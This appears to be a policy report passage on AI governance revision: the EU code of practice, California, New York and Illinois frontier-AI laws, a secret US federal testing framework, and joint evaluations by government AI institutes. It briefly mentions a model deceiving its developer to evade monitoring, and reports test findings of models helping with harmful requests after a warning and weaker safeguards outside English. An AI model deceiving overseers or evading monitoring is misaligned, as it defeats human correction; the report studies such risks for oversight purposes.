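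Measure 7.6 requires a new Model Report whenever the company has good reason to believe that its justification no longer holds. The examples cover most of the ways an evaluation requirement can become outdated. They include giving a model new tools, letting it use more computing power when it answers, building it into new products, and a serious incident or near miss involving it or a similar model. A company may also have to update its report if researchers find better evaluation methods or new evidence casts doubt on whether its tests predict behaviour in real use. The measure would therefore apply if improved scaffolding showed that a model was much more capable than its developer had thought. If the company itself makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

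Even without such a trigger, companies must update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They can skip the update if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

Under Measure 1.3, a company must assess its framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and earlier if an incident or a change in its models gives it reason to. The assessment must cover whether the framework suits the company's current models and those it expects over the next 12 months, and whether the company has followed it, including any failures and the reasons for them. If the company then changes the framework, it must record how and why, and give the AI Office the new text within five business days of approving it.

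The changelog would have helped with the problem that Stelling and colleagues found in 2025, when some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. But a company can still relax its rules just before they would apply, because the code has no waiting period and does not require the AI Office to approve the new version. The Office learns of the change afterwards and can then question it.

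The public learns less because Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and allows them to remove sensitive commercial information.

Incidents have stricter deadlines. Measure 9.3 gives a company two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The company must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

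### Revising the code itself

The AI Office has committed to reviewing the code at least every two years. If that period runs from publication, the first review is due by July 2027. The office can also propose updates in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the Act. The experts who chaired the drafting went further by recommending regular reviews with input from independent experts, and emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases.

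Because the code is voluntary, the Commission cannot impose a new version on the signatories. It will share any updated text with them and invite them to sign. Its published answers do not cover what happens to a company that declines. The closest rule is that a company that opts out of a whole chapter loses the easier way of showing that it complies with the duties in that chapter. By analogy, a company that declined an update would probably have to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. It could argue that the old text is still good enough, since the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate. The AI Office could reply that the state of the art has advanced.

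The AI Office could manage that dispute with one company. If several of the largest signatories declined together, it would have to examine each of them separately, and the drafters already thought it badly understaffed in 2025. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and they wanted a team to follow developments at the frontier because nobody at the AI Office had that job. The right to decline therefore gives large companies some say over revisions, beyond any influence they had over the original draft. That right could also defeat the purpose of an emergency update if the companies the update was meant for had to sign it first.

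The Commission can avoid this difficulty by interpreting the existing text. On 28 October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on Commitment 8, which covers responsibility for managing risk inside a company. Measure 8.1 calls for clear roles in overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking risks. The report adds a detailed checklist and draws on practice in other dangerous industries.

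This was a sensible place to begin because Stelling and colleagues found that most companies were furthest behind the best existing practice in governance. An interpretation also takes effect more easily than a revision, since nobody has to sign it. But companies can dispute whether a recommendation goes beyond what they agreed to, and a checklist cannot remove a measure that has turned out to be wrong.

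### The Signatory Taskforce

The code's nearest equivalent to peer review is the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs. Its stated purpose is to help companies apply the code consistently. Membership is optional, but most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI Rules*.

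The Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered three main topics, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The AI Office explained ways for companies to study how people use a released model and combine what they learn with earlier test results. It also went through a copyright measure on programs that collect training data from websites. The third topic was "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company adjust its own safeguards or plans when a competitor releases something potentially unsafe. The AI Office told the companies to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

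This last discussion addressed a real weakness, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have such provisions and could end up lowering their standards together. Measure 4.2 contains no exception for competition, so the AI Office could have held that a signatory's framework may not include these clauses. It chose to tolerate them within limits. The members shared a strong interest in that decision.

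On this evidence, the Taskforce offers discussion and guidance but not peer review. In CADE's account, the AI Office presented its views and the companies discussed them. The account does not mention anyone presenting evaluation results or explaining a poor one, as the heads of American nuclear utilities had to do in front of one another. The companies may have been more candid than a short public summary suggests. But they are commercial rivals, which the nuclear utilities mostly were not, and they may not want to discuss unreleased models in front of one another.

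The AI Office could still organise a comparison without revealing trade secrets. It receives the Model Reports, so it could show the Taskforce how different companies elicited the same ability and how much their results differed, without naming the companies. Companies could also begin with the pooled forecasts that Measure 1.1 allows. They would have to discuss when they expect their models to reach dangerous capabilities, but would not have to disclose how they test for them.

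### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, obtain access to their models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, failing to provide information or refusing access to a model.

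These powers are a much stronger threat than the extra paperwork that non-signatories face, but they apply to signatories too. They give every provider a reason to comply with the Act, whether or not it agrees with the code.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Mätzler found the AI Office very cooperative before August. The requests indicated that it now expected companies to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose and whether they carry systemic risk. It also expected them to have prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or found another way to comply with each chapter. The office also asked providers of models with systemic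 risk about their duties under Article 55.

Much of this concerns whether companies have the required arrangements in place, which is a reasonable way to begin. To learn which evaluations work, a regulator will also have to ask how companies tested for the same risk and why their results differ. The AI Office has partly prepared for this by appointing a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build products on other companies' models. The drafters of the safety chapter had asked for the whistleblower channel in 2025. These channels are useful because providers otherwise supply most of the evidence about themselves.

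Enforcement began on time even though the Union postponed other parts of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The amendment also gave the AI Office a larger role in supervising some systems built on general-purpose models. From December 2026, it will also ban AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

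The delay also affects the code. Lewis and colleagues expect supervising high-risk systems to produce evidence about general-purpose models, because many high-risk systems use these models. But if the AI Office reviews the code by July 2027, the rules for high-risk systems will not yet apply, so most of that evidence will not yet exist.

### Whether the Act is experimentalist

In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) compare the Act's arrangements for monitoring, reporting and coordination to experimentalist governance, citing Sabel and Zeitlin. The Act does resemble it in that the Act sets a broad goal, companies choose how to meet it and report to a central body, and both the code and the law provide for review. Buscemi and colleagues think the Act lacks a common way to connect these parts and pass what one organisation learns to the people who can change the rules. One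 member of the team works at the AI Office, so the paper benefits from inside knowledge but is less independent of its subject.

The paper proposes a five-stage cycle, from which it takes its name. An organisation maps a legal requirement onto something it can test, assesses its system, and reports the results. Others learn from the accumulated reports, and someone adapts the practice, the guidance or the law.

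Buscemi and colleagues' trial with a Luxembourg bank illustrates the missing connection. The researchers and the bank's staff tested a customer service chatbot for bias, using more than a hundred challenges in three languages. They found no open discrimination, but the chatbot's safety filter refused some requests that mentioned one group of people while accepting similar requests that mentioned another. The bank decided to adjust the chatbot. Other companies' filters could easily have the same fault, but the Act reserves formal reporting for more serious matters, so the finding did not reach them. The researchers acknowledge that their trials show only that the five stages can describe such cases, not that using them improved the outcome.

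They also see a particular difficulty with general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, national authorities act as intermediaries between companies and the Union, and can compare experience from many companies before passing it on. General-purpose models largely lack this intermediate level because the AI Office supervises them directly. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to risks, but it has no supervisory powers, and it is not yet clear whether it can replace national authorities. In 2001, European water policy involved 15 governments, each with its own officials and methods, that could question one another. Under the code, the companies would have to question one another instead.

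Deckenbrunnen and colleagues describe learning under the Act with a bathtub-shaped diagram made famous by the sociologist James Coleman. Pressure runs down one side, from the Commission to the companies that must carry out the law. The companies change their practices, and evidence about what worked is supposed to travel up the other side. In between, agencies, advisory groups and standards bodies translate the law for companies and collect evidence for the Commission.

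The AI Office has several of these roles. It enforces the rules, advises companies on them, helps to develop codes of practice and reports to the Commission on how the system is working. It is not legally independent of the Commission. Because one body does all this, a Model Report can lead to a better rule sooner. But the AI Office will also help to judge how well its own code has worked, and it may be slow to conclude that a measure it has been enforcing was a mistake.

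Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also argue that some legal uncertainty is useful, because fixing the details too early would stop companies and regulators from learning what a requirement means in practice. This supports the choice not to name particular tests in the code. But uncertainty helps the regulator learn only if companies have to explain how they interpreted the requirements. Otherwise a company can choose the least demanding reading of a vague rule, and nobody will discover that a better one was available. Companies must give such explanations in their Model Reports, so how the AI Office treats those reports matters more than the exact wording of the code.

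The three papers on learning under the Act are mostly conceptual, and two share the same two lead authors, so they are not independent evidence that the system works. Experience with financial "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, gives some reason for caution. Buscemi and colleagues cite a 2025 review of ten years of these sandboxes, which found limited evidence that benefits for the participating companies had led to better regulation for everyone else.

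It is too early to tell whether a review will change a rule over somebody's objections, which is the stricter test. In September 2026, the Commission still presented the code as the text published in July 2025. The first review will show whether evidence from the Model Reports leads to different requirements, and whether companies that preferred the old ones sign anyway.

Lewis and colleagues find that the AI Act gives the people it is meant to protect a small formal role. These people can complain to a national authority, ask for an explanation of certain decisions made with the help of an AI system, and rely on whistleblower protections. Only signatories can join the Taskforce, where companies and the body that will review the code discuss how to apply it.

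## American state laws and federal testing before release

The United States has no federal statute comparable to the EU's AI Act, but three states have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. These laws give the states documents, most of them public, rather than access to the models. Since June 2026, federal agencies have examined some models before release under a framework they refuse to publish.

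### What California asks of developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The online archive that hosts AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The law applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It does not cover models trained with less computing power, however dangerous they are. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with revenue of $400 million would have to publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but would not need a safety framework.

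The law covers "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

A large developer must publish and comply with a framework describing how it handles ten subjects. These include its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

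This makes it harder for companies to weaken their commitments without explaining why. The public also learns more than under the EU's code, because it gets the reason for the change and the text, minus any redactions for trade secrets or security. But the reason can come after the model is released. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 eight days after narrowing the security standard the model had to meet. Under SB 53, a developer could make such a change, release the model, and explain the change three weeks later.

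When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential reports on the risks of using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The definition is narrow. The theft of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so a thief could copy a frontier model without the developer having to report it under this law. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially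 greater catastrophic risk. California will mostly receive reports of harm that has already happened, whereas American nuclear operators report equipment failures and the EU's code lists near misses among the reasons to reassess a model. Starting in January 2027, the office must send legislators a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information on incidents, which may be too general for companies to learn much from each other's mistakes.

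By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. The department can only advise, so legislators would have to pass any change. The review covers who must have a framework but not what a framework should contain.

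### A weak framework that a developer follows

Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a materially false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The law does not penalize a developer for having a poor framework. For example, a developer could set its biological weapons threshold so high that no foreseeable model will reach it, and plan to check with a single written test. SB 53 would give the state no ground for a penalty if the framework addressed all ten subjects and the developer followed it and described it truthfully.

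Legislators knew this when they voted. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The state's remaining options are indirect. Legislators can amend the law, and developers' duties under other laws still apply. California can also sue after something has gone wrong, as it sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in.

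The penalty gives developers an incentive to promise less. A developer breaks the law if it skips a two-week laboratory study it promised, but not if it never promised one. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend phrases such as "may consider". The fine alone is a weak incentive, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. But public proof that a company had broken its own safety rules would be embarrassing, and a vague framework makes such proof less likely.

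California had a reasonable case for leaving the content of developers' frameworks open. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and a law that named particular tests would have gone out of date. But SB 53 requires developers only to describe how they incorporate standards and best practices, while the EU's code requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations. Still, since 2026 California law has required companies to follow their frameworks, which were previously only promises.

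The bill also became weaker in the legislature. According to the committee's analysis, amendments meant to answer its opponents removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, replacing it with yearly advice from the Department of Technology.

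### What New York and Illinois change

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that it closely follows California's law.

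New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a fifth of the time California allows. It also charges large developers fees to pay for oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, though legislators left out audits and whistleblower protections. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, and the department has broad power to write rules. This power is the most important difference from California's law for a regime meant to be revised repeatedly. If it extends to what a framework must contain, New York could set a minimum standard and raise it later without new legislation. How the department interprets its power won't be clear until it issues rules.

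Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. Incident reporting starts in January 2027, also with a 72-hour deadline, according to the software vendor Carahsoft. The duty to publish a framework starts in January 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. From the same date, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither of the other states requires this. California's legislators had planned to require audits starting two years later than Illinois, but dropped the measure. Illinois can also fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier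 AI*.

An auditor with access to internal records can find a skipped test that the public would never hear about. But a company with a weak framework can still pass a compliance audit, because the audit only checks whether the company follows that framework. California cannot fine a company for having a weak framework for the same reason. Anthropic's yearly outside check already has this limitation.

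| Experimentalist function | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad goals and provisional measures of progress | A goal, but no measures | As in California | As in California |
| Discretion over how to pursue the goals | Yes, very wide | Yes, unless the regulator's rules narrow it | Yes |
| Reporting and peer review | Reports, but no peer review | Reports to a specialised office, but no peer review | Reports and a compliance audit, but no peer review |
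| Revision in the light of results | Developers review frameworks yearly; a department advises on three definitions | The regulator can write new rules | Largely modelled on California |

None of the three laws requires developers to examine one another's methods, though outside researchers can compare the published frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues did. The states could also learn from one another. In a few years, they should be able to see whether a 72-hour deadline produces worse reports than a 15-day one, or whether audits find problems. The federal government would be the obvious body to make that comparison, but it opposes the laws.

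### A classified benchmark and a 30-day window

Federal testing began with voluntary agreements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests developers' models by agreement and cannot block a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not include other frontier developers or provide for public transparency about the tests.

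President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a separate process. According to an article in Just Security, he had abandoned an earlier version in May, hours before its signing ceremony, over concerns that it would slow American companies in their competition with China. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, that some industry officials wanted 14 days, and that the final order allows 30.

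The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets that description.
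3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. It also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

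The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, even though the state laws and most companies' frameworks are meant to catch such models. The order does not mention CAISI. It requires the agencies to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, when they design the process, but the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the decisive judgement about a particular model and is not required to consult either.

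The favourable article in Just Security calls a government benchmark a sturdy foundation for reviewing models because it could measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Its only criticism is that the review is not binding. Another advantage is that an agency that runs the same test on several companies' models can compare them in a way that no single developer can. However, the Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme will miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

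### The restrictions of June 2026

Ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, and the restriction as a ban on its use by foreigners. Threat Beat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026) reports that the department acted after warnings from Amazon and other companies. Anthropic withdrew both models. The department let more than 100 American institutions regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, according to the same briefing, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

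The agencies had until 1 August to produce the benchmark and its threshold, so the department was not enforcing a finished version of either. The department's legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's website points out that a model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them. A foreign user has at most "potential access" to them, which the department's own export bureau has said is not a release of technology. The department could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered their weights came from a Biden-era rule that the bureau had rescinded in May 2025.

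OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June and, at the government's request, limited it to a small group of trusted partners. RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026) reports that the company thought such arrangements should not become the long-term norm. Twelve days later Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one does. He reasons that a company that has seen a competitor lose its best product will not treat a request as optional. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same conclusion on 26 June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another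 administration might have done something similar. He objects to the lack of published rules, court review and authority from Congress. An openly established licensing system, which is a rival to the experimentalist design, would normally have all three.

The objection about authority is strong. A second article in Just Security argues that the President could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme without a statute, and the order cites no statute that would allow one. The word "licensing" matters less than how the pressure works. The June action is a penalty default for the voluntary scheme. In the inequality C < p × D, D is now the loss of a company's most valuable product for weeks, and after 12 June no developer could assume that p was close to zero.

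### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished their framework by the August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials told companies at the White House that they would not publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details.

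Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to evaluators abroad, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

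The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Within two weeks the government had handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but the government refused that too on 30 October, as The Information reported in November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

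Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index of withheld records that came with the refusal. The index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government gave as its record on legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model early. The first message is dated 25 June, the day before GPT-5.6's limited release and more than five weeks before the framework was complete. Officials were therefore deciding who could have early access while still writing the rules for it.

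### Who can learn from secret requirements

The order directs agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, so they can replace it when models become too capable for it. The federal process could therefore be quicker to revise than any of the state laws. The NSA may well be learning a lot about how to measure hacking ability, and developers in the scheme may learn where their models fall short.

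Everyone else learns very little. Suppose the government restricts two models in the autumn and none in the winter. Outsiders cannot tell whether the winter's models were safer, the agencies raised the threshold, the benchmark stopped detecting the danger, or the decisions reflected favouritism. An independent researcher who has found a better test has no way of knowing whether the government needs it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that companies without a briefing might not join the scheme because they knew too little about it.

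Congress is in a similar position. The government says its new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, GOLD EAGLE, depends on legal protections that were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress acted. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would therefore be useful for only weeks. The government's refusal came a month after the deadline.

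There is nevertheless a good security case for keeping some of this secret. If the agencies published the benchmark's tasks, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and scores would mean less. The tasks may also reveal unfixed software flaws or how the NSA attacks computers. Hostile governments would learn from a published threshold what level of ability American agencies consider dangerous, and thieves would see from a list of trusted partners which organisations already have a powerful hacking tool. The government gave broader reasons, telling Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the lists of partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds as of early November.

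These arguments apply to the test and the names much more than to the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that "there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark" but none "to hide how the program works". Similarly, anyone can read the EU code's rules for a Model Report, while the report itself stays largely confidential. The American agencies could describe how a developer applies, how it can challenge a decision and how long each stage may take. They could also announce when they have changed the threshold, without giving its value. None of this would help a hacker. The government says it cannot separate out any part of the 60 pages for release, but even if that is true, it could write a public summary.

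The administration's other defence of keeping the framework secret, according to the Daily Signal, is that the document is still evolving. That is a poor reason for secrecy in a regime that expects to revise its rules. European water officials called their guidance "living documents" and published it anyway, so that people could see what had changed. A day after Axios reported that the American framework excluded open models, whose weights anyone can download, the Daily Signal reported that the administration was considering including them. If it does and the framework stays secret, a company preparing to release such a model will have to rely on someone telling it about the change.

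## Evaluators checking each other's work

INPO inspects nuclear plants by sending people from other operators to spend two weeks on site, but no organisation inspects AI developers this way. Three practices come closest. Government AI institutes have tested the same models together, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and outside evaluators have reviewed the evidence behind companies' safety claims. How well each works as peer review depends on whether the reviewers do comparable work, whether anyone can compare their results, and whether anyone has to respond to the findings.

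### The institutes' network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Each member takes part through a public body that tests or studies AI, such as the EU's AI Office. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute, the network now concentrates on the science of evaluation. The UK is coordinating it in 2026.

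The network has published three joint exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for a later one and found none.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and a multilingual benchmark | 14 on the multilingual benchmark | United States, UK and Singapore |
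| February 2025, multilingual strand (a second strand covered cybersecurity) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Five kinds of harmful request | 10 | Singapore, with independent runs by Japan and Australia in one language each |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models acting as agents | 156 tasks per language, using simulated tools | 9 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
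| July 2025, cybersecurity | Two unnamed open models acting as agents | 119 hacking exercises | Not a variable | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |

### One model, three scores

The pilot is the clearest case of competent teams getting different scores from the same model. The American, British and Singaporean institutes chose old public benchmarks for it because they wanted to compare methods, not learn anything new about Llama. One was GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the Americans scored the model at 96.4%, the British at 94.8% and the Singaporeans at 89.9%. The model got nearly three times as many problems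 wrong in Singapore's test as in the American one.

The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's output and to how the software picked out the final answer. If a model works through a problem correctly but runs out of space before stating the answer, the software may find no answer, or mistake a number from the working for one, and mark the problem wrong. After the teams fixed such faults, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

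On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed, and tuned to the test | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |

The score, called F1, combines precision (P), which falls when an answer includes things it should not, with recall (R), which falls when it leaves things out:

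F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

All three scores are valid. The American figure is the best guide to what a determined user could get out of the model, and the lower scores are closer to what a casual user would see. The American team changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so its result does not show how much each change contributed.

These tests gave the model no tools, but the 2025 hacking exercises show how tools and repeated attempts can also change a result. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that one model succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others for 45 of the 79 tasks in one benchmark. A team that counts a task as solved after a single success in ten will therefore report a much higher score than a team that averages the attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance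 of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 30%, ten attempts give about a 97% chance.

Removing a tool for running Python code made one model use 120 times as many tokens on the same benchmark. The model often found a way around the missing tool, so its success rate fell only a little. A team with a tight token limit would probably have seen a larger drop. In another task, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

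### Graders who disagree

In the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Native speakers and a separate language model judged the answers of the two models tested. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the native speakers found, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in languages other than English.

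The comparison of human and machine graders was more useful than these averages. On 400 Japanese prompts, people judged 81 of one model's answers unacceptable. The machine grader rejected only 41 of those, and none that people had accepted. An institute relying on the machine grader would have reported about half as many unacceptable answers. Across the languages, the most common cause of disagreement was an answer that began with a warning and then helped with the harmful request anyway.

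Human graders also disagreed: French and English graders read answers with similar content about disabling copyright controls, but only the French graders thought the answers were detailed enough to act on. Canada's institute pointed out that a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright infringement under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016. A single laboratory working in English could easily have missed these differences.

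The third exercise moved from conversation to agents, which take actions with tools. On fraud and data leaks, one model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. These figures don't measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not complete it. Canadian graders suspected that the models sometimes resisted malicious instructions in Farsi only because they could not carry them out. If so, a more capable model could be less safe. The two machine graders' judgments differed from people's on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language.

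The institutes learned from one round to the next. Japan's team had objected that human graders in the second exercise could see the machine's verdicts. In the third, Singapore kept the verdicts out of the human graders' main worksheet, and the organisers used two machine graders instead of one. The published report still needed another check. In its detailed analysis, raising temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E and left Model F largely unaffected, but its conclusions swap the two models.

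### What the guidance changed

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators in July 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators always grade outputs in the same way, but allows them to prompt models differently to find out the most each can do. This distinction would have helped in the pilot by showing that Singapore's arithmetic score needed correcting, while the tuned American prompts on the reading test were legitimate for measuring each model's best performance.

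The guidance also tells evaluators to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, and to check a sample of machine grades against human ones. They should keep full logs and record the model version, the company serving it and the settings. These records would make it much easier to find the cause of a difference like the one in the pilot.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the joint exercises. The guidance relies heavily on a draft by the American standards institute NIST, and the AI Security Institute already separated its tuning questions from its test questions. NIST said in a statement by CAISI (2026) that the consensus behind the network's work reflected many of NIST's own efforts.

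The guidance excludes agents, safeguard tests, tests of a model's behavioural tendencies, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. Companies rely on several of these to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will turn to agents next. The July 2025 exercise already produced some suggestions, including setting the token limit beyond the point where more tokens stop helping. For the two models in that exercise, 2.5 million tokens was plenty. In 2026, McFadyen and colleagues found all ten of their models still improving at 50 million on a different set of hacking exercises. The recommendation still holds, but a limit of 2.5 million would have been too low for those later tests.

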